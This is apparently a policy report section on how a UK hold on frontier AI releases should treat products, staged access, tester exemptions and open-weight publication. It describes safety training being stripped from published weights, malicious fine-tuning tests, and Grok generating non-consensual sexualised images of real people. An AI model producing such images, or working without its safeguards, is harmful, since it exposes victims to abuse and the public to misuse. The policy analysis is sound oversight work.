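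A company can release a product built on a model before it releases the model itself. In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. It ran on a version of o3, a model that OpenAI did not release under its own name until April. The company published a safety report on the tool 22 days after launch, TIME reports. If a standstill had covered only the launch of o3 as a separate model, OpenAI could still have sold Deep Research.

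When a developer adds a new model to its own existing product, the order should bind the developer, which controls both. A hold would be least disruptive before integration, when existing customers would lose very little. The search engine or assistant would keep using the previous model, and most users would not know about the delay. The exception is a phone or laptop that stores the new model on the device. The manufacturer might have to delay the device or ship it with an older model, and a device that contains the weights also raises the problems of publishing them.

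Some products use a model without giving the public real access to it. If an email company uses a new model to sort spam, the recipient cannot ask it how to break into a power station. An assistant that answers typed questions does give the public access, as does a search engine that writes its own replies. The release event could be defined by whether a person outside the company can send the model a request and receive something the model generated in response. This definition would exclude the spam filter but cover the assistant and the search engine. It would also cover a pharmacy's label checker, but officials could consent to its release.

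### Products from other companies

Adding a model that is already lawfully on sale to another product should not be a release event. Suppose a travel company adds a chatbot to its website, using a model that has been on sale for six months. Anyone who wants to misuse that model can already buy it from the developer, so holding back the chatbot would not stop them. If such launches counted as release events, officials would face thousands of them a year. The travel company would still have to obey consumer, data protection and equality law.

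If the developer gives the travel company a model that is not yet on sale, it breaches the hold when it supplies the model, before the chatbot goes live. The same rule applies to supplying a sister company. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, treats one company as the provider of the social network X and another, xAI, as the provider of the standalone Grok chatbot. A hold on a new Grok model would stop xAI from supplying it to X's provider, because that company is a separate legal person, regardless of who owns them both.

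The travel company is most at risk from an order made after launch, because its chatbot would stop working even though the order bound only the developer. A recent change at Google suggests a less disruptive method. On 18 September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, so a developer can evidently refuse new customers while continuing to serve existing ones. Officials could ask for this when the danger comes from new users, but it would not stop a malicious user who already had access.

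The other method is to send customers' requests to a different model. From 15 December 2026, Google will automatically pass requests for Gemini 4 Argon to the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, and existing software will keep working because both models accept requests in the same format. During a hold, a developer could do the reverse and pass requests for the suspended model to its predecessor. The travel company's chatbot would keep working, though its answers would be somewhat worse for a few weeks. This requires the predecessor to be still running, so an order should be able to forbid the developer from retiring it.

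An order addressed only to the developer might leave cloud companies that run the model on their own machines free to continue, depending on their contracts with the developer. The order should therefore bind these companies too, once officials have given them a copy of the order.

### Grok's image feature

Some harm comes from a product feature, and a test of the model's most dangerous abilities would not cover that harm. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains that xAI created Grok as a general-purpose chatbot and that X took it to a much wider audience by building a version into its social network. Around the end of 2025, people on X began asking Grok to edit photographs of others, including by removing their clothes, and Grok's account posted the results there.

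The numbers are uncertain but large. The research group AI Forensics studied Grok's images and 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. "Minimal attire" is broader than illegal imagery and would include a user's own holiday photograph. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds spoke of more than 3 million sexualised images but gave no source for the figure.

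Dodds argued that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented any of this. Narayan answered that some of the images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). On 15 January it reported that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account making intimate images of people. If Ofcom finds a breach of the Online Safety Act 2023, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

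In February Ofcom explained a gap in its powers under the Online Safety Act, which covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. The Act applies if Grok makes an illegal image and somebody shares it on X, but its duties on illegal content do not apply if Grok makes the image in a private conversation in its own app without searching the web. Ofcom (2026) said that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service, and could consider only whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography.

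On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case against X to the duties on illegal content, after X tightened its controls on children's access to pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open after nine months, with no provisional finding. The same day, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok still made sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people in them had not consented. Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok.

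### Regulating each use or the model once

The government prefers regulation "at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors", as Baroness Lloyd of Effra put it. This is sensible because two products built on the same weights might draft mortgage recommendations and hospital discharge letters, and a single AI regulator would know less about either task than the bodies that already supervise banks and hospitals.

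Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, quotes Lloyd and argues for regulating the model as well as its use. If a model ought to resist attempts to talk it out of its safeguards, the state can require this once of a few frontier developers, rather than thousands of times of the companies that build on their models, which mostly lack the means to do it. Ritchie compares this with road safety, where the law covers both how people drive and whether the car has seatbelts. Only the developer can reduce some dangers at source, such as help with hacking a bank.

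Gemini 2.5 Pro supports Ritchie's argument. A general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users belongs to no sector, and a point-of-use regulator would have had nothing to act on until somebody misused it. A model-level rule would have required one set of tests from one company before 25 March. Google's own results suggest officials would then have allowed the launch, so skipping the check probably did no harm on that occasion, although nobody outside the company could have known that in March.

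Grok is a harder case for both sides. Point-of-use regulation did have a law to enforce, and X changed its product within days of Ofcom's first contact. However, the images spread much faster than a regulator can investigate, and the law did not apply beyond the social network. Requiring xAI to prevent its models from undressing real people would have covered both X and the standalone app. Parliament has since chosen to extend point-of-use regulation instead. Narayan told the Commons in May that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content.

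The kind of standstill AISI's work would support is a poor remedy for the Grok case, though. Officials could check a model for help with nerve agents or cyber-attacks and clear it without testing how it edits photographs. Much of the harm also came from the product around the model, which let people request an image of a stranger and publish it in the same place. X could restrict that feature without withdrawing Grok, whereas a hold on the model would also have blocked unrelated uses, such as summarising the news.

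The Online Safety Act required X to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service, so even a law that regulates the point of use can apply before the use begins. But the Act does not make the company wait for anyone to read the assessment. Parliament could add a short waiting period for features that alter images of real people, so that Ofcom could read the assessment before launch. This would deal with another case like Grok more precisely than extending a frontier standstill to every new feature. The standstill could then apply only to the model and bind mainly the developer. A feature that gives a cleared model a seriously dangerous new ability would still need attention as a material change.

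For illustration only, the wording added to the core order might be: "A developer makes a model available to a person if it enables that person to send requests to the model and receive content generated in response, directly or through any product or service, whatever the developer calls the release. This order binds another company that hosts or offers the model only after the Secretary of State has given that company a copy of it."

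## Access for testers and selected customers

The core order requires officials' consent before a bank can privately trial a new model or outside testers can access it. Parliament has to decide how freely officials should consent, because developers now give access to many of their strongest models in stages, starting with a small group.

Developers have good reasons to start with a small group. If something goes wrong, a developer with forty customers knows who they are and can close their accounts. Customers also try things that the developer's own staff would not think of. When a model is good at finding security flaws, early access lets the companies that maintain important software fix their flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Some reasons are commercial, since a developer short of chips cannot serve everyone at once and the first customers may pay well.

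Staged access is the hardest act to classify because it is both a precaution and a release. It limits harm and produces evidence that officials need, so banning it would leave them with little more than laboratory results. But if the first stage had no limit, a developer could give thousands of people access to a dangerous capability before AISI had finished any tests.

### Claude Mythos Preview

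Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision mainly to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity.

This programme, called Project Glasswing, had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations also got access (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it, so a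 hold triggered by the announcement would have come too late to prevent that use.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Glasswing partners were better placed to find out because they run such systems.

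Ministers have told Parliament that AISI engaged with Anthropic before deployment. AISI's account gives no date for its access, so some partners may have had the model first. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint, which AISI tested in May, finished the same simulated attack in six out of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete. Officials who had consented to limited access in April could not have assumed that their consent still suited the model in May.

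At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, it objected because of the risk of misuse and because Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use of the model. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

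Five weeks later, on 2 June, the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, twice as many as the White House had opposed adding. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of working closely with the government and others beforehand, but doesn't explain why the government changed its mind. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access.

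The misuse objection was reasonable. The Next Web reports that a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced the programme, although the details remain unclear. The computing objection should concern British drafters, because a department that uses a model itself has an interest in keeping other customers from using it. The statute should therefore let officials refuse access only because of danger.

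The programme also did a lot of good, because by June its first partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity. A standstill without exceptions would have delayed their discovery, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have models this strong within 6 to 12 months.

By the autumn Anthropic had turned the programme into a standing scheme with three tiers of access, which security teams can apply for. The access given to selected customers has also changed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which is on public sale, are the same underlying model. The public version has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while vetted organisations get more of its abilities. Consent for selected customers should therefore specify who may join and which safeguards the developer may relax.

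### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google moved much faster with Gemini 4 Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon* as the company's strongest model, with leading cybersecurity abilities. The first users were a subset of "cyber defenders", according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Google planned to extend access gradually to trusted partners in its Fairwind Program and promised it to everyone else "as soon as possible", without giving a date. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release.

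Fairwind is Google's restricted-access scheme for security work. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced it in September, when it had more than 650 partners. They include government agencies, Google Cloud customers, and operators of healthcare, telecommunications, energy and financial networks. Partners must give access only to their own security staff and use protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

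Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), after a 13-day restricted stage. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala) reports that Google opened its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, in a similar order.

Thirteen days of early access is useful to a hospital with an urgent flaw to fix, but it is shorter than either waiting period in Senator Warner's two bills. If a British review took 30 days and started with the first selected customer, the public would have had Carbon for more than two weeks before officials reached a view. An exemption for selected customers must therefore end at a definite limit that does not depend on the developer's timetable for the next stage.

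### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, is open to far more people. Users can verify their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID and then face fewer obstacles when they use OpenAI's models for security work (Willison, 2026). In April the company planned to extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) links this plan to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users.

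An identity check deters some criminals and helps the police find others, but it does not show that a person has a good reason to use the model. Anyone with a passport can pass one, so releasing a model with no other condition counts as a public launch. Willison notes that OpenAI's best security tools required a separate application.

In June OpenAI gave a much smaller group access to GPT-5.6. The US government had asked it to begin with approved partners, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI complied but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this should not become the normal procedure, because it keeps the best tools from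 cyber defenders, among others. This is a serious objection, and a statute should address it with deadlines and published criteria, which the June arrangement lacked.

### Exempting evaluation

AISI and other testers need an exemption from the standstill. California's exemption, which covers access with the "primary purpose" of evaluation, is too loose for a standstill, and the 2026 launches show how a developer would use it. Anthropic called Glasswing a "research preview", charged nothing at first and asked partners to share what they learned. OpenAI wanted its GPT-5.6 preview to show "whether legitimate users can still complete normal work reliably and efficiently". That is sensible to test, but if normal work counts as evaluation, the exemption would cover every customer.

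What an outsider does with the model's answers is a better test of whether it is a tester than whether it pays. A laboratory is evaluating the model if it asks the model to break into a dummy network and writes up the result. But a bank that uses the model to find and fix flaws in its own software is a user, even if its feedback helps the developer. A ban on payment would prevent the crudest abuse, in which a developer sells subscriptions and calls the buyers testers. It would not have covered Glasswing's free credits, and a developer could avoid it by giving the model away and charging more for something else.

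Testers also need strict security, because they may receive a more dangerous version of the model than any customer does. Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview with no safeguards and used it for some of its risk assessments. The developer should have to give AISI the testers' names before testing starts, so that officials would notice an unusually large test programme, such as one with five thousand members. AISI should be able to object to a tester on security grounds, but it should not choose all the testers, because independent testers are most valuable when their findings might embarrass the government as well as the company.

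### Naming who may have access

Parliament could exempt classes of user, such as government testers and the people who defend essential services. The first class is easy to define, because it could consist of AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. The second is much harder to define narrowly. Google's categories for Fairwind, for example, include financial networks and "core technology platforms", which describe many of a developer's best customers. A bank might qualify through its security team and then let its marketing department write advertisements with the model. A British exemption should address this by copying Google's rule, which confines access to security staff.

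The alternative is a list of named organisations. The US Commerce Department used one on 26 June, when it partly lifted its order against Anthropic and allowed Mythos 5 to go to the entities named in an annex to its letter. These were roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026). A list avoids disputes about whether an organisation belongs to a permitted class. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A hospital could not safely build its defences on access it could lose at any time. Lists also favour organisations that officials already know, so a small water company might never appear on one.

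The two methods work best together. The statute could define which kinds of organisation may apply, and officials could then approve applicants by name. Officials would have to decide within a few days and give reasons for any refusal. Anthropic should find this hard to oppose, because in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) it supported a power to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

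### Limits on numbers and conditions on use

A cap on users would set a definite limit, but officials would have to decide what to count. Anthropic counts organisations. That is a poor unit for a legal limit, because one organisation could be a software company that builds the model into a product with a million users. Officials should count the people who can send requests to the model, directly or through another company's product. They should also include everyone who has had access since the hold began. Otherwise the developer could stay under the cap by giving one group access for a fortnight and then replacing it with another.

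Even an accurate count of users is a rough measure of danger. One skilled attacker with automated agents could do more damage than a thousand careful engineers, and the group that got into Mythos on its first day was small. Officials should therefore still vet users, and use a cap to limit the damage if they misjudge someone.

Security and logging conditions address that risk more directly. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos customers for 30 days to look for misuse. Until a system for monitoring data on customers' own machines is ready, it exempts some customers who already had an agreement that it would store nothing. Some banks and hospitals have good reasons for such agreements, but an attacker could also benefit from one. The greater weakness is that a log records an attack after the model has helped with it. If logging were the only condition, a developer could sell the model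 to everyone in the country and still comply.

### When the group grows

The release event should be the first time an outsider uses the model for their own work. The law could then treat each expansion of access as a new release event. Under this rule, officials would have had a formal decision to make about Glasswing in both April and June, when the White House had to rely on an informal objection.

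A full waiting period each time access expands would be excessive. Carbon went from a subset of defenders to Fairwind partners and then to the public. With a 45-day wait for each of those two expansions, the process would have taken at least 90 days instead of 13. Developers would also learn to ask for the largest possible group at the start. Requiring fresh consent for the larger group would be enough, within the existing hold and with a short deadline for the decision.

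Developers might split one large increase in the number of organisations with access into many small ones. If the rule applied only to increases of more than ten organisations, a company could add nine every day. Officials can prevent this by comparing the current total with the last total they approved.

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A 90-day hold begins on 1 March. That day, the developer opens its model to 40 organisations: 4 testers and 36 that defend essential services. On 1 April, it wants to expand to 400 organisations by adding 240 more defenders and 120 ordinary businesses. Each organisation has 20 users, so the total would rise from 800 to 8,000. On 1 May, the developer wants to give access to 40,000 individual account holders, all with verified identities. The table applies each rule separately, assuming that officials grant every consent requested under the last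 rule.

| Rule | 40 organisations | 400 organisations | 40,000 account holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemptions | All 40 need consent, including AISI | All 400 need consent | All need consent |
| Strict evaluation exemption | 36 need consent | 396 need consent | All but the testers need consent |
| Loose evaluation exemption | Developer argues that all 40 are testers | Developer tries the same argument | Argument very weak |
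| Testers and defenders exempt | All admitted | 120 businesses need consent | Most need consent |
| Cap of 2,000 people | Within the cap | Exceeded by the 101st organisation | Far above the cap |
| Security and logging only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fresh consent when users more than double | Consent for 800 people | Needed for the 81st organisation | Needed for the 16,001st person |

Suppose AISI discovers on 20 April that the model can disable a power station's safety systems. With logging alone, 8,000 people would already have access. The cap would have limited access to 2,000 people, but it would also have shut out most of the 240 new defenders, who might include the power station's own security team. Exempting testers and defenders would have let that team in and kept the 120 businesses waiting, but 5,600 people would have had the model. Under the last rule, officials would have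 had to decide at the start of April, before the tests were finished. They could have admitted the power companies first and everyone else later.

A combination would work better than any one of these rules. Testers would have a strict exemption. Defenders would need consent by name, with a limit on the number of people given access and conditions on security and logging. Ordinary businesses would usually wait for the hold to end. They would have to use an older model for some weeks, which seems fair while officials do not yet know what the new one can do.

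Illustrative wording to add to the core order might be: "The developer may give a person access solely to test the model or its safeguards if the developer has first given AISI that person's name, AISI has not objected on security grounds, and the person does not use the model or its output for any other purpose. Any consent to other access must name the permitted organisations and state the maximum number of individual users and the security and record-keeping required. The developer must obtain further consent before exceeding those limits."

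## Publishing a model's weights

A developer can cap the number of users, log their requests and threaten to close accounts only while it keeps the weights on machines it controls. It gives up all of these controls when it posts the weights for anyone to download. If officials regret consenting to an API launch, the developer can switch the API off the same day, but nobody can switch off published weights. A hold on them is therefore useful only before publication.

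### What the developer gives up

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open-weight models come with "no undo button". If officials served the core order after publication, the developer could comply by deleting its download page, but everyone with a copy could keep using the model.

Undoing a published model's refusal training takes little expertise, and some people do it by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for ordinary purposes, and they warn that standard tests often miss the change.

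The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, because their requests never reach its servers. A licence that forbids certain uses is a weak substitute for monitoring. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls for "stronger safeguards for irreversible release". It is particularly concerned that Chinese developers' open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt, could become embedded across the British economy. "Irreversible" is a better word for a drafter than "open" because it describes the effect of publishing the weights. A company that published weights under a restrictive licence could deny that they were open, but it could not get them back.

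Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that American export law can still reduce the risks, but only if it is applied at the right chokepoints. For a standstill, the right chokepoint is the upload of the model's weights.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In July it delayed the release for more safety testing, although no law required the delay or the tests. In August it published two models under the name gpt-oss.

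The company expected attackers to alter the model, so it tested what they could achieve by altering the model itself. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, using tasks related to creating biological threats and letting the model browse the web. They also trained it in hacking, using competition exercises that required it to break into a practice system. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

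OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's internal rules call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI concluded that they could not, even with training tools as good as its own. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "High".

The other question was whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say that gpt-oss may have advanced open models' biology capabilities slightly, and that the findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

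This is the right kind of test for a hold, because it measures what an attacker could do with the files. The finding that both models were below "High" is stronger evidence than the comparison with o3. OpenAI's customers used o3 behind filters and monitoring, and a slightly less capable model with neither might be more useful to a criminal. But the "High" finding describes only what fine-tuning could achieve in August 2025, and anyone with the files can try better methods for years afterwards. AISI should therefore want a model to pass such a test comfortably.

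Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with their safeguards deliberately removed have appeared since OpenAI published the model. OpenAI had planned for this, so it does not prove that the company was wrong to publish. But an official who had cleared gpt-oss because it refused dangerous requests would have been relying on a safeguard that users could soon remove.

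Özcan and colleagues object mainly that OpenAI made the decision under its own framework, without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A British hold in July 2025 need not have lasted longer than OpenAI's own delay. It would have given AISI time to check the results before OpenAI published the weights, and required the same evidence from any other developer it covered.

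The testers in the gpt-oss study measured a model that they had already altered to represent the worst case. Their approach answers some people's argument that reviewing open models is pointless because reviewers test a model with its guardrails and criminals use one without them. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press also disputes this argument, although it describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered.

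The US government has apparently taken the opposite approach. It finalised its voluntary review of frontier models in August 2026, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the review excludes open-weight models. This exemption is odd because open-weight models are the ones for which a late review is useless.

### The tiers in *Beyond the Binary*

*Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes degrees of openness between full publication and none. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, without holding its weights. The paper also acknowledges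 that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

The tiers differ in how much a developer can undo:

| Tier | Who receives the weights | Can the developer end access? |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | No |
| Verified download | Approved researchers | Only if every recipient deletes its copies |
| Sandbox | No outside user | Yes |
| No release | Nobody | Nothing to end |

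"Demonstrated safety" determines a model's tier. The developer has to test the model against specific threats to show that the proposed degree of openness is safe enough. Özcan and colleagues want bodies such as AISI to develop the thresholds and test methods. They recommend AISI's "safety case" approach, in which a developer makes a precise claim about safety and supports it with evidence and argument.

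The scheme has no figures for its thresholds, so Parliament could not copy it into a statute as it stands. Developers would want to know beforehand how much help with a pathogen is too much, and the select committee's first complaint is that the UK has not defined acceptable harm. Ministers should publish thresholds, on AISI's advice, before they impose the first hold on weights.

The case for common thresholds is still good. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated the same month, scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's risk tests, so the comparison does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but it suggests that the caution applied to a model depended heavily on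 which company trained it.

### A model already cleared for API use

A developer with a cleared API needs permission again to publish the same weights, because officials cleared those weights together with the safeguards around them. Officials may have accepted a model that can give a good deal of information about nerve agents because a filter blocks the questions and the developer can close accounts, but publication removes both protections.

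The second review could often be short. If AISI has already tested the model with its safeguards off, it mainly needs to test what malicious fine-tuning can add. If officials clear the weights for publication first, an API release needs no second review, because anyone may then run the weights as an API.

Once the core order has expired, it does not require this separate clearance. Suppose a 90-day hold begins on 1 March and AISI finds nothing alarming in the API version. The developer could open the API on 1 June and post the weights on 2 June, before anybody had tested a fine-tuned version. Publishing weights should therefore be a release event in its own right, even for a model that has been on sale for a year. The developer would have to give notice, which would start a hold.

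It is harder to decide what should happen if AISI has not finished when that hold ends. Officials can suspend an API after launch, but they cannot withdraw published weights. However, if the developer could never publish without approval, a slow office could turn a standstill into a ban by not replying. A fairer rule would allow one extension, for which AISI must identify the unfinished test, and then require a decision with reasons that the developer can appeal. A permanent refusal would need a separate power, which Parliament should debate openly instead of letting officials renew holds indefinitely.

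### Cloud hosts and research partners

Developers often train models on rented machines, so the weights may be stored in another company's data centre long before launch. If that counted as giving the weights to "any other person", a developer would breach the order just by saving them there. The order should exempt a host that stores or runs the weights only for the developer, keeps them secure and cannot use them itself. It should not exempt a cloud company that sells its own customers access to the model, because that is an API launch even though the developer isn't the seller.

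A research partner is different because it wants the weights for its own work. Some research does need them, such as studying how a model represents information internally. The number of copies starts small, but one careless or disloyal recipient can make the release irreversible. Weights have leaked even when the developer chose who received them. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy for anyone to download. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed version of one of the French company's models.

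The exemption for testers should therefore cover access through the developer's servers or a sandbox, but should not by itself let testers take a copy of the weights. A laboratory that needs a copy could apply for consent by name, state where it will keep the files, and delete them afterwards. AISI should follow the same rule where it can, because a government building holding the weights of every unreleased frontier model would be an attractive target for spies.

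### Thefts, leaks and partial copies

A developer should not be guilty of breaching a hold if somebody steals the weights, because the theft is not the developer's act. It should be liable if it ignored the security conditions, and it should have to report the loss at once. The hold should also continue after a leak. If it ended automatically, a developer that was impatient to launch would have a reason not to look hard for the employee who leaked the weights.

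Officials should still reconsider what the hold achieves. If thousands of people have the stolen weights, attackers can use the model while hospitals and power companies wait for permission. The sensible response would be to give defenders API access quickly, even if the public launch has to wait.

Other people will re-upload leaked files. Officials could serve the order on large hosting sites, as they would on cloud companies, and require them to remove copies. This would make the weights harder for casual users to find, but determined users could still get them directly from other people's computers. Pursuing everyone who reposts a model its developer published lawfully would make little sense. Altered versions that those people make are a separate question, as are weights published abroad.

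A developer could also publish only part of a model. An adapter, for example, is a fairly small file of changes that a user loads alongside an existing model to alter its behaviour. If the existing model is public, publishing an adapter in practice publishes the combined model. If the existing model is closed, the adapter is nearly useless to an outsider unless the weights leak later. The definition also needs to cover compressed copies, since the Mistral leak involved one, and files that a developer posts in several pieces.

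It would be better to base the definition on whether a person with the files, and anything else already public, could run the frontier model or something close to it. A list of file types would soon be out of date. This test would cover a powerful adapter for a public model and exclude a few harmless layers posted to illustrate a research article. People would disagree about what counts as "close", but AISI could settle most disputes by assembling the pieces and testing the result.

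### The case against a special rule

Open weights let outside researchers examine a model directly instead of relying on the developer's account. They also give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they could not otherwise get. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. Özcan and colleagues cite this as a sign of the benefits but concede that there is little direct evidence of the economic effect.

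Permanence benefits users because they can keep running a downloaded model after its developer withdraws it. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access to them. A hospital running a downloaded model on its own computers would have been unaffected, and could also have kept its patients' data on site. A hold of some weeks would only delay these benefits, but a permanent refusal would prevent them, which is another reason to keep the power to delay publication separate from the power to refuse it.

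The argument about competition intensified in July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia organised an industry letter defending open weights. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed it some days late and Anthropic did not sign, and argues that holding open-weight models back would damage the wider industry. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

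Companies that sell access through an API gain when a free competing model is delayed, so officials should treat their warnings about a competitor's weights with some suspicion, though a narrow rule is better protection. Among the ten most-downloaded open text models in mid-2025, some were about 400 times the size of others. A standstill limited to frontier models would not restrict the small ones or most of the people who build on them.

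The most serious objection concerns marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to existing dangers. AIPGWG (2024), a working group on AI policy, quotes a definition by Kapoor and colleagues that compares open models with closed ones and existing technologies such as web search. On this view, holding back a British or American model prevents nothing if an attacker can already download an equally capable one from a Chinese company.

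In a 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency NTIA considered staged release and government approval before publication. It recommended that the government not restrict model weights at that time, but monitor the risks and remain able to restrict them later. Whether that is still good advice depends largely on how far open models are behind the frontier.

### What the gap means for a hold

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In July, AISI had estimated four to seven months, as Hedlin (2026)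 notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

These figures weaken the marginal-risk objection for the very best models. Without the developer's release, nobody could download an equivalent of the world's leading model for about three months, or one equally good at hacking for six or seven. A 90-day hold would fall almost entirely within that time. The jump in what people could download would be larger still if a company published a model stronger than anything on sale, since Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use.

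The objection is sound for a model that only matches Kimi. A hold on Amazon's next open model would delay an American competitor while the Chinese one remained available, and Hedlin already fears that the United States will cede this field to China. Officials should be able to clear such a model within days.

The developer should have to show that, in the abilities that worry AISI, its model is no more dangerous than models whose weights are already public. A general benchmark score would not be enough, because a model could match Kimi on an average of many tests and still be months ahead of it at breaking into networks.

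Officials also need a fixed limit. If they compared each model only with the latest public one, they could approve ten small improvements in a row and end up with a dangerous model that nobody had decided to allow. They can avoid this by using both of OpenAI's questions for gpt-oss. They can use the "High" threshold, which does not move when a rival publishes something, to decide whether a model is dangerous, and the comparison with other open models to decide how long the hold needs to last.

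The gap also limits what any hold can achieve. Claude Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026, so a gap of six to seven months means downloadable models might have matched its hacking ability by October or early November. A British hold cannot extend that period if a developer elsewhere publishes first, but it can give the people who run hospitals and power stations some of that time to repair their systems.

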